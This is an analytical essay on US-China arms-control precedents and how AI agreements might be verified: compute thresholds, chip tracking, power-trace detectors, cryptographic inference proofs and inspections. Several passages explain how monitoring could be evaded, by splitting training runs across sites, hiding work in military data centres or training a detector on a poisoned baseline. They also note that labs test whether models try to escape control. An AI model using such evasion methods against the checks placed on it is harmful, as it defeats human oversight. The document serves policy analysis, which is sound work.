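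The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a missile in the banned range 16 days later, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such weapons to the Philippines. The white paper objects to such deployments in Asia but doesn't mention the Russian missile. It also leaves out that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of missiles in this range. The United States left partly because of that buildup.

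China did sign the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and later punished Chinese companies for shipping Iranian oil. In its next defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote only that the issue had "taken an unexpected turn", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control*. Of these exits, this one best supports the fear that a state can comply and still lose what it was promised.

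New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Blame for its end is harder to assign. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (Albertson, 2026) says this left the treaty a "hollow shell". In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump didn't accept. DiNanno said in Geneva that the treaty had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and all of China's, and he called its expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

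The quickest reversal concerned AI itself. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to give the government their safety-test results. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was a domestic rule, so revoking it broke no promise to China, but the repeal was a recent example of Jervis's observation that leaders cannot bind their successors.

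These withdrawals were open, and the United States gave the six months' notice that the ABM and INF treaties required. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side can prepare. For AI, six months' notice might be too short, because a company that had quietly prepared for the withdrawal could use the time to get further ahead.

### Secrecy and the weaker side

A country with few nuclear weapons has a reason to hide them, because an enemy that knew their number and locations might destroy nearly all of them in a surprise attack. A country with thousands would have plenty left. The Chinese government therefore argues that each country should decide for itself what to reveal, and the white paper calls transparency "in intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present, citing China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as an example. Americans answer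 that satellites can't verify intentions.

Wu wrote that China came to see arms control, beginning with the test ban of 1963, as a tool that the superpowers used to hold it back. History gives this view some support. That July, John Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, or would accept American action to stop it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States was trying to contain China, though the treaty also reduced a real danger from fallout.

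China now refuses to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals. According to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said in October that joining disarmament talks would be neither fair nor reasonable. An analysis in the Hindustan Times, *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, argues that China first wants about 1,780 warheads, as many as the United States and Russia each keep ready, and cites a Pentagon forecast that it will get there around 2035. DiNanno complained that China still denied the existence of missile silos that commercial satellites had photographed. Wu, who puts the number of new silos at 320,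 thinks China should now accept measures that reduce the risk of war, but also thinks Washington would have to accept that each country can destroy the other.

If Beijing treated AI the same way, it would refuse limits until its models matched America's. That wait might be much shorter, since the AI gap is a matter of months, while the nuclear gap is thousands of warheads. But according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Jonathan Czin, who handled China on Biden's National Security Council, said the Chinese see arms-control talks with Washington as a trap meant to contain them. If they do, catching up may not reassure them.

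China's record on inspections is less uniform than the nuclear case suggests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had accepted 701 international inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories. The white paper claims that no other member has received more. The inspectors work for an international body that applies the same treaty to every member, and their visits don't expose weapons that China needs for its defence. The United States also accepts these inspections, though a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national-security grounds.

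Beijing may be relaxing its nuclear secrecy. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that the Chinese raised first, according to a source in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Former American officials quoted in the article suspected that China was only trying to create a good mood before a summit. The United States could easily test the offer by proposing dates.

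### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, though both looked like technical judgements.

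A rough calculation shows that the difference between three and seven inspections mattered little. Suppose that seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, that one was a bomb, and that inspectors picked sites at random. They would have a 6% chance of finding the bomb with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. In the toy example used earlier, a side must be 67% confident that the other will comply if it cannot detect cheating. Three inspections would lower the required confidence to 64% and seven to 60%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but having seven inspections instead of three would still not have made a bad deal good.

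Each side's position on the number of inspections had political origins. The Americans wanted 20 in 1960 and came down in steps, guided by what the Senate would ratify. Khrushchev thought he had been generous, since he regarded inspectors as spies and believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. The American said he had mentioned eight to ten. Neither leader could easily give way after that. In August 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could be detected from a distance, but left underground tests legal. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

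### Inspections that worked

The INF Treaty is the best-known case of enemies successfully checking each other's compliance. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 a year by the end of the inspection period. Each also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

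The Votkinsk plant in Russia had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage, so American inspectors had to tell the two apart. As each container left the plant, they could X-ray only part of the missile inside, which let them rule out an SS-20 without learning much about the SS-25. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved several missiles out before the Americans could scan them. The two governments settled the dispute, and inspections continued until 2001, as scheduled in the treaty.

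American officials said that Russia began flight-testing the forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s, after inspections had ended. American intelligence still found the missile, but after publicly accusing Russia, the United States spent about five years trying to bring it back into compliance. The delay fits Iklé's warning that detection alone achieves little.

### How each side chooses its cases

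| Agreement | Could outsiders inspect? | What happened | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | The Soviet Union cheated for almost 20 years | Americans |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | No, satellites only | The US left in 2002 | Chinese |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, until 2001 | Both sides complied for years, Russia later cheated, the US left in 2019 | Both |
| Pledges on short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | No | Both cut deeply, but Russia kept more | Americans |
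| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Yes | China reports 701 inspections | Chinese |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Not yet | The US alleges Chinese tests, which China denies | Both |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Yes | Inspectors confirmed compliance, the US left in 2018 | Chinese |
| Hacking agreement, 2015 | No | Theft fell, then the US alleged new violations | Americans |

DiNanno told the Geneva conference that in the 1991 pledges, as in many other agreements, one side had "earnestly abided by its commitments" and the other had disregarded them. Outside estimates put the Soviet stock of short-range nuclear warheads above 10,000 in 1991, and Yeaw put Russia's at about 2,000 in 2026. Russia may have broken parts of its pledge, but it didn't simply ignore it. The white paper is just as selective. It presents the United States as having abandoned the INF Treaty but omits that Russia had violated it.

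Much of this evidence also concerns Russia. The Soviet germ programme and Russia's INF violation are weak evidence of whether China would keep a promise, and China had never joined the ABM and INF treaties that the United States left. Few cases involve direct dealings between the United States and China. The most useful is the hacking agreement, which partly succeeded and whose ending is disputed.

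### Which lessons carry over to AI

The INF inspectors counted missiles, which are large and stay destroyed once cut in half. The owner of a trained AI model can copy the file before deleting the original in front of an inspector. The chips and data centres that train models are easier to find. War on the Rocks places them between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one use, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. An agreement about AI computing could therefore borrow more from the INF Treaty than an agreement about who may possess a model.

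Chemical weapons inspections are a better precedent for AI than the 1987 INF Treaty, which covered missiles owned by two governments. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and chemical weapons inspections cover thousands of ordinary factories whose owners also have trade secrets to protect. The 508 industrial inspections in China are some evidence that Beijing will let foreign inspectors into private companies when the rules are the same for everyone.

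The speed of change in AI is harder to deal with. The INF Treaty used the same range limits for 31 years, but an AI limit set in computing operations would weaken each time researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with less computing. Negotiators would have to revise it often, and each revision would reopen the argument over which side it favoured.

Arms control also worked best when neither side expected to win outright. According to War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were about equal and could destroy each other. A government that expects a lasting monopoly from AI has much less reason to stop. The two sides don't always have to start out equal, though. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, because the final number was zero for both and the treaty removed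 American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. China might accept an unequal sacrifice in AI for a similar gain, but a freeze at present levels would not offer one.

The lesson of the American exits applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depends on presidents and not on the technology. The 1963 dispute over inspections is relevant too. Negotiators who have to choose a computing threshold or a yearly number of inspections will probably present their choice as scientific, and critics in both capitals will call it too high or too low. If the two governments can't agree, they may do what Kennedy and Khrushchev did and ban only what each can detect from outside the other's country. In AI, such a ban would cover models released to the public but not secret training.

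## What verification could show and what it would expose

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories may show an enemy what to attack. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A country must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but revealing too much exposes its weaknesses. If no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, both countries keep arming, although both would prefer a deal.

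After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors could search Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence agencies used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq had lied to the inspectors for years, but its complaint that the inspections helped American spies was true.

The toy example left out the secrets that inspections would reveal. Suppose this exposure takes c points from each country, whether or not anyone cheats. A country that gains less from the deal would then tolerate less inspection. If it gets 4 from mutual compliance, it would still prefer the deal to an open race, which is worth 2, as long as c is less than 2. Under the freeze that preserves the American lead, China gets only 2.5 from mutual compliance, so it would refuse to sign if c were more than 0.5.

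In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied why some technologies are harder to inspect than others, looking at how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widespread, a close look also shows them business and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

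Compliance with AI commitments is hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Inspections could also expose secrets, because one data centre may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers in the same week.

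### A declared-training agreement, step by step

War on the Rocks used a deliberately demanding agreement as its test case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computing and let monitors follow it. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical office run by both countries would compare those records with lists of chips and could ask for a visit if they did not match. The agreement would not limit how capable a model could be.

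How hard the agreement would be to police depends on its computing threshold. Researchers often measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take at that rate to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^24.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 | Would satellites spot it? |
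|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 12 days | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 months | 28 hours | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 years | 12 days | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | 4 months | No |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

The joint office would first have to find the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for ten hidden sites of the largest size in the table.

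New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the processors. An official at each factory could register every chip and track it to a declared data centre. All of these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, so the register would begin where American influence is strongest. China would probably see the register as a continuation of the export controls unless the same rules applied to Chinese chipmakers and American buyers.

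**Data centres.** Satellites can look for data centres without the other country's permission. A site with 10,000 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat, and the cooling towers or large chillers that remove it look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that looked for such signs found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government disguising a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

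**Power supply.** A data centre draws nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, which makes it stand out from offices in a utility's records. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has counted also draw steady power, so the records can only suggest places to look. American inspectors would also depend on China's state-owned grid companies to hand over the records, and might reasonably doubt the data.

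Power measurements are more informative at the level of a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses current without cutting the cable, to record an AI chip's supply current over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). He built a detector using only data from the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

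The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that inspectors need an honest recording of permitted work to set up the detector. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

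Kimpson's method suits a complete pause on training better than the agreement described here, which would let companies keep training. An inspector would have to know whether a run had used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is legal without a declaration, or 2 × 10^26, which is not. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checking the size of training runs arguably the more demanding task, but warns against neglecting it, because such checks would allow some training to continue.

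A company's logs contain only what it chose to record. An inspector can test them by repeating a few randomly chosen steps of a declared training run on another machine and checking whether the results match. This requires the training code, the data and the model's weights at each of those steps, which a company most wants to protect. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the part of the chip that processes it and can certify what software is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks confidential computing is good enough today for low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. The most secret work would first need heavy investment in security.

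**Staff.** Employees know about runs that no instrument has detected, so most proposals include interviews and protection for whistleblowers. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips may have only a handful of workers who could report it. Interviews would also not fully ease the American fear of being the only side bound, because a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret run could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. The agreement could oblige China to protect her, but she would have to trust China to do so. Interviews carry a risk for the host government too, since inspectors would learn which engineers matter most and could try to recruit them.

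### What would get through

Military data centres are the largest gap. The checks above would reveal a secret army project only if inspectors could count the chips in military buildings. If the agreement exempted those buildings, a laboratory could move a training run into one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a fairly optimistic assessment of checking compliance with data-centre rules but describes severe political barriers to checking AI in weapons.

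A laboratory could also divide its work among several companies. Ten companies with 1,000 chips each could train one model together and reach 10^26 operations in about four months, while each truthfully reported a tenth of that. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange data over ordinary networks, but researchers keep finding methods that require less exchange. Inspectors could see every site and still not notice that they were all working on the same model.

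Better algorithms would also make the threshold less effective. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 4 × 10^24 after three years, and 1,000 chips could train it in six weeks. To still cover such a model, the threshold would have to fall so far that it applied to sites satellites cannot find.

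Some proposals therefore restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such limits and concedes in its impact statement that this kind of work could also help people evade them. Limits on research are much harder to check than limits on chips because an engineer can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few machines.

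### What the checks would reveal

Even honest records would reveal a lot to a rival. According to War on the Rocks, a monitor could learn from chip inventories, network traffic and usage how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Companies could try to hide this by reporting only totals, but a series of totals may still show when a laboratory runs its big experiments. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

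The article proposes that any monitoring channel should have "filterability", meaning that it should reveal only whether the inspected country is complying and let that country check exactly what information left the building. The article acknowledges that it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined government.

Better analysis worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy in one respect, because a system that is good at spotting a forbidden run in faint signals is also good at extracting secrets from them. So when one country improves its detection, the other has a reason to offer less data. It might blur its records, which would leave more doubt about compliance, and critics in the first country could cite that doubt to demand more access.

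### The joint paper of November 2026

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments. They draw on past cooperation between governments, then ask how to turn a general aim into a claim that somebody can check. The group includes Wang Dong, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, and Jeffrey Ding, an American who studies Chinese technology. The paper was published by the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists.

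A commitment to "keep AI under human control" is too vague to inspect. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives examples of narrower claims, such as that a group of chips is only running finished models. Another example is that the model a company uses for its own research is one that passed certain tests. Both governments could agree on what would count as a breach of either claim.

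Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that any practical arrangement will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of the authorities and companies concerned.

Oversight, which relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, is the oldest of them. China has accepted 701 chemical weapons inspections, which shows that it will allow oversight under some conditions. But AI auditing hardly exists yet as a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions, and proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit can establish. It says the field still lacks enough auditors, credible supervision of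 them, clear liability rules, and incentives that would reach every leading developer, including those abroad. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that Chinese, American and European rules all rely partly on companies' reports about themselves, which cannot replace outside checks.

Proof-based methods use mathematics to reduce the need for access. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it built with two universities and the company StarkWare. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Preparing the model took 39 minutes, and checking the proof for a reply of about a thousand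 tokens took 17 seconds.

Proving a reply took about 72 times as much computing as producing it, and 94 times under the heaviest load. That is too much to do for every reply, but inspectors could check one in a thousand, picked at random after the company had committed to its answers. This would add about 7% to the computing. If a company used an undeclared model for 1% of a million replies, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

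Anthropic says such proofs could help to check "compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), but they would do so only in part. FlashProve covers replies. It cannot yet prove anything about a training run, and it cannot show that a company has no second data centre. The team does not promise that the running code matches the version it proved correct, so somebody has to check that by hand.

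Infrastructure-based checks rely on evidence from the computing equipment. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with devices that copy the traffic between machines so that inspectors can rerun some of the machines' work. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. Each project uses a single rack, whereas a frontier data centre has thousands.

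More ambitious designs put the monitor next to the chip. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that would watch the data going in and out, block forbidden computations and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Its design would be public, and a group of countries would have to agree to any change in its rules. But neither country would want to rely on a chip the other might have altered. *If you can't trust then verify* calls a chip that both sides trust a likely "non-starter", and describes a design called the Glass Perimeter instead. Inspectors would physically examine the building, and an optical splitter would copy any light signal carrying shared data, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

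Each of the three approaches checks something the others miss. A proof can show that a declared model produced a declared reply, detectors on the power cables can show whether the chips were doing anything else, and a person has to confirm that the cables run as shown in the plans.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to compare their methods before relying on them in a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification research as a promising area for rival states to cooperate on. A joint test could use an old open model and rented chips, so that neither country would have to reveal secrets.

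None of these tools is ready to police a treaty yet. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is no expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again, which makes verification valuable to the companies too, because a shutdown would cost them far more.

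### MIRI's stricter draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt to superhuman AI that could last for decades, and its researchers published a full draft agreement in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Each could also use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance.

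| | Declared-training agreement | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Allowed if declared and monitored | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| Smaller runs | No duty below the threshold | Need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Must appear in inventories if covered | No more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place |
| Research | Unrestricted | Bans on some work that advances AI or undermines the checks |
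| Inspectors | Visit when records do not match | Have continuing access to the chips, at least at first |

MIRI's upper limit is lower than the computing that went into models already in use by 2025. MIRI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft would apply to small companies and university departments. By the estimate above, satellites could reliably find only sites with at least 600 times that many chips. Enforcement would therefore depend on the chip register, informers, financial records and searches.

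The limit is low so that someone who hid a small group of chips would gain little. A group of 16 would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. A country that wanted to break the rules would have to gather many more chips, and each purchase or delivery would give inspectors another chance to notice.

The draft would benefit China in a way that a freeze at the frontier would not, because American companies could no longer use their larger supply of chips to move ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". American laboratories would keep the stronger models they already have, but nobody could build on them. MIRI also admits that inspections might leak sensitive information and that authoritarian governments could abuse the system. It accepts both risks because it thinks the alternative could be human extinction. A government that puts that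 danger at 10% may find the bargain reasonable, but one that puts it near zero would be giving up its secrets for very little benefit.

### When a checking tool looks like containment

Verifying a treaty would require knowing where chips are, and the United States already wants to know that to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced American chips to have a way of verifying their location. In the simplest design, a server at a known address sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without stealing its secret key.

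On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the H20 chip. It cited American calls for chip tracking, and experts who had said Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Two weeks later Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to see whether buyers diverted them to China. The report did not confirm the regulator's suspicion, because the trackers were not built into the chips, but it did show that the United States was willing to track AI hardware in secret.

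Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort checks by what they establish: where a chip is, who is using it, and whether the use is forbidden. They look for methods that American officials, exporters or approved auditors could introduce in about a year to enforce export controls, and add that the same mechanisms could help monitor future international agreements. They are probably right, and this overlap is also why Beijing is wary, since a location check that enforces an American ban on a Chinese data centre would work the same way if it were renamed a treaty check.

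Treaty proposals often include measures that China objects to. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips and four include kill switches, which would let someone disable chips remotely. The American government would be very unlikely to accept a switch that let China disable chips in the United States.

One way to tell a verification tool from a containment tool is to check which countries it monitors. If chips in Texas had to respond to a server in Shanghai as quickly and as often as chips in Shanghai responded to one in Texas, Beijing would find it harder to call the system containment. Washington would then face the disadvantage China faces now, because the responses would help a foreign power map its data centres. Neither the Chip Security Act nor American export rules offer China such reciprocal monitoring.

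### Pacing automated research

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon do AI research by itself, with serious risks. They wanted governments to be able to control the speed of development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

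The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that usually argues for faster innovation, published a detailed response. It found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating their research, but weaker evidence that this was already speeding up AI progress as a whole. It also complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything and suggested a conditional version, in which experts would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or practical applications. Under this plan, progress might still be much faster than it is now.

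Several of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification. A consortium led by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would build test sites and one fully verifiable data centre, and the American dialogue with China would prepare verification measures. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing that don't depend on anyone's cooperation and so would still work if talks failed.

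The same list includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. Amodei combined the two policies in September. A Chinese official reading the recommendations could easily conclude that the verification consortium was part of the effort to stay ahead, even though IFP says its measures should not put more cautious countries at a disadvantage.

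A limit on the pace of automated research would be harder to check than a limit on training runs. AI systems that do research spend much of their time reading results, writing code and proposing experiments, which a detector on the power cable would classify as inference. The experiments themselves may be small. A data centre full of these systems could therefore pass a check that it was only running finished models, and its declared training could stay below the threshold.

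Inspectors would need to know which model was doing the work and what it was working on. FlashProve-style proofs might eventually confirm which model it was without revealing the model itself. But learning what it was working on would show inspectors the company's research plans, which are probably its most valuable information. The rule that the letter's signatories most want would therefore require the most intrusive inspection.

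### Warning without proof

Even if every tool worked, inspectors could not prove that no engineer had thought of a better algorithm, or that no copy of a banned model survived somewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. That would not help with a copy made before the inspectors arrived.

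Governments may therefore have to act on evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China is hiding a forbidden run, and its monitors would raise an alarm 80% of the time if there were such a run and 10% of the time if there weren't. After an alarm, Washington should put the chance of cheating at 67%, and without one, at about 5%. A 67% chance would justify Washington asking for a visit and getting its own chips ready, but it would not persuade many allies to impose sanctions, as the dispute over the two small tremors in China in 2020 suggests.

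Treating every alarm as proof of cheating would also be dangerous. If each country had a 10% chance each year of causing a false alarm, the chance of five years without one would be about 35%. Two honest governments that walked out at the first alarm would probably lose their agreement within five years. They would need an intermediate step, such as a visit within days to the site that caused the alarm, and would have to agree beforehand on how many visits each could demand. Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on such a number for a nuclear test ban in 1963.

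The visit would also have to happen quickly. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, which is less time than diplomats would usually need to agree on who could enter. A site with 10,000 chips would take four months, which would leave time to act on a warning.

A War on the Rocks article describes advance warning of large training runs as a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but one that could make surprises less damaging. Warning may suit China better than a freeze. Both countries could keep building stronger models as long as they declared their largest runs, so China could keep catching up and its payoff from complying would not fall as it does in the toy example. According to the article, whoever is ahead would probably resist more, because giving notice would weaken their advantage. American critics who fear a secret Chinese project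 would have a better chance of hearing about it in time, but Washington would have to tell Beijing whenever OpenAI or Anthropic was about to start a large run.

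## Steps that do not depend on the other side's compliance

Either country could make its own AI safer without waiting for an agreement. A laboratory that checks whether its models try to escape control lowers the risk of an accident at home, whether or not its foreign competitors do the same. In the toy example, a side needed to be 67% confident that the other would comply, because complying alone left it with 0 points, compared with 2 for an open race. Suppose instead that testing slows a country enough to lose it 0.1 points but prevents accidents that would lose it 0.3. Testing while its rival races then gives it 2.2 points, more than the 2 it would get without testing, so it should test even if it is certain that the rival never will.

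Protecting a model's weights from theft is a similar step, and it is more useful if the rival cheats. The rival may still resent it. A September *Global Times* editorial attacking Amodei's essay described protecting weights as one of the measures meant to contain China.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". He wants each government to reduce AI's dangers because its own security requires it, and he expects both to make the most important decisions at home. Talks would still be useful because the two sides could tell each other about new threats and ways of detecting them, and each would learn what precautions the other takes. Without that information, he argues, each side's leaders will assume the other has given up on safety in order to win.

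Sheehan's method does not require either government to believe the other's promises. American officials can't rely on Chinese officials saying they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought about the problem. In the toy example, China stopped wanting to cheat on an unfavourable freeze once it counted the danger of an accident, so Washington has good reason to find out whether Chinese officials do count it. Sheehan admits that people who understand a risk may still not act on it. The method also needs engineers, because a treasury secretary and a vice-premier can't judge each other's testing.

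Sharing safety techniques with a rival may also make its models more capable. Sheehan's rule is to share a technique when it improves safety much more than capability. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can measure whether a model is 25% safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a hard case. Developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, which makes it refuse more harmful requests and also makes it a much better product.

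In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for helping a rival with safety by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States benefited whether or not the Soviet Union kept its treaties, because a stolen or mishandled Soviet bomb also endangered Americans. China asked for similar help in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared the details would reveal too much about American weapons.

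### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have begun something close to what Sheehan proposed. On 19 May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides then held a session during September's trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although officials had already met in Geneva in 2024.

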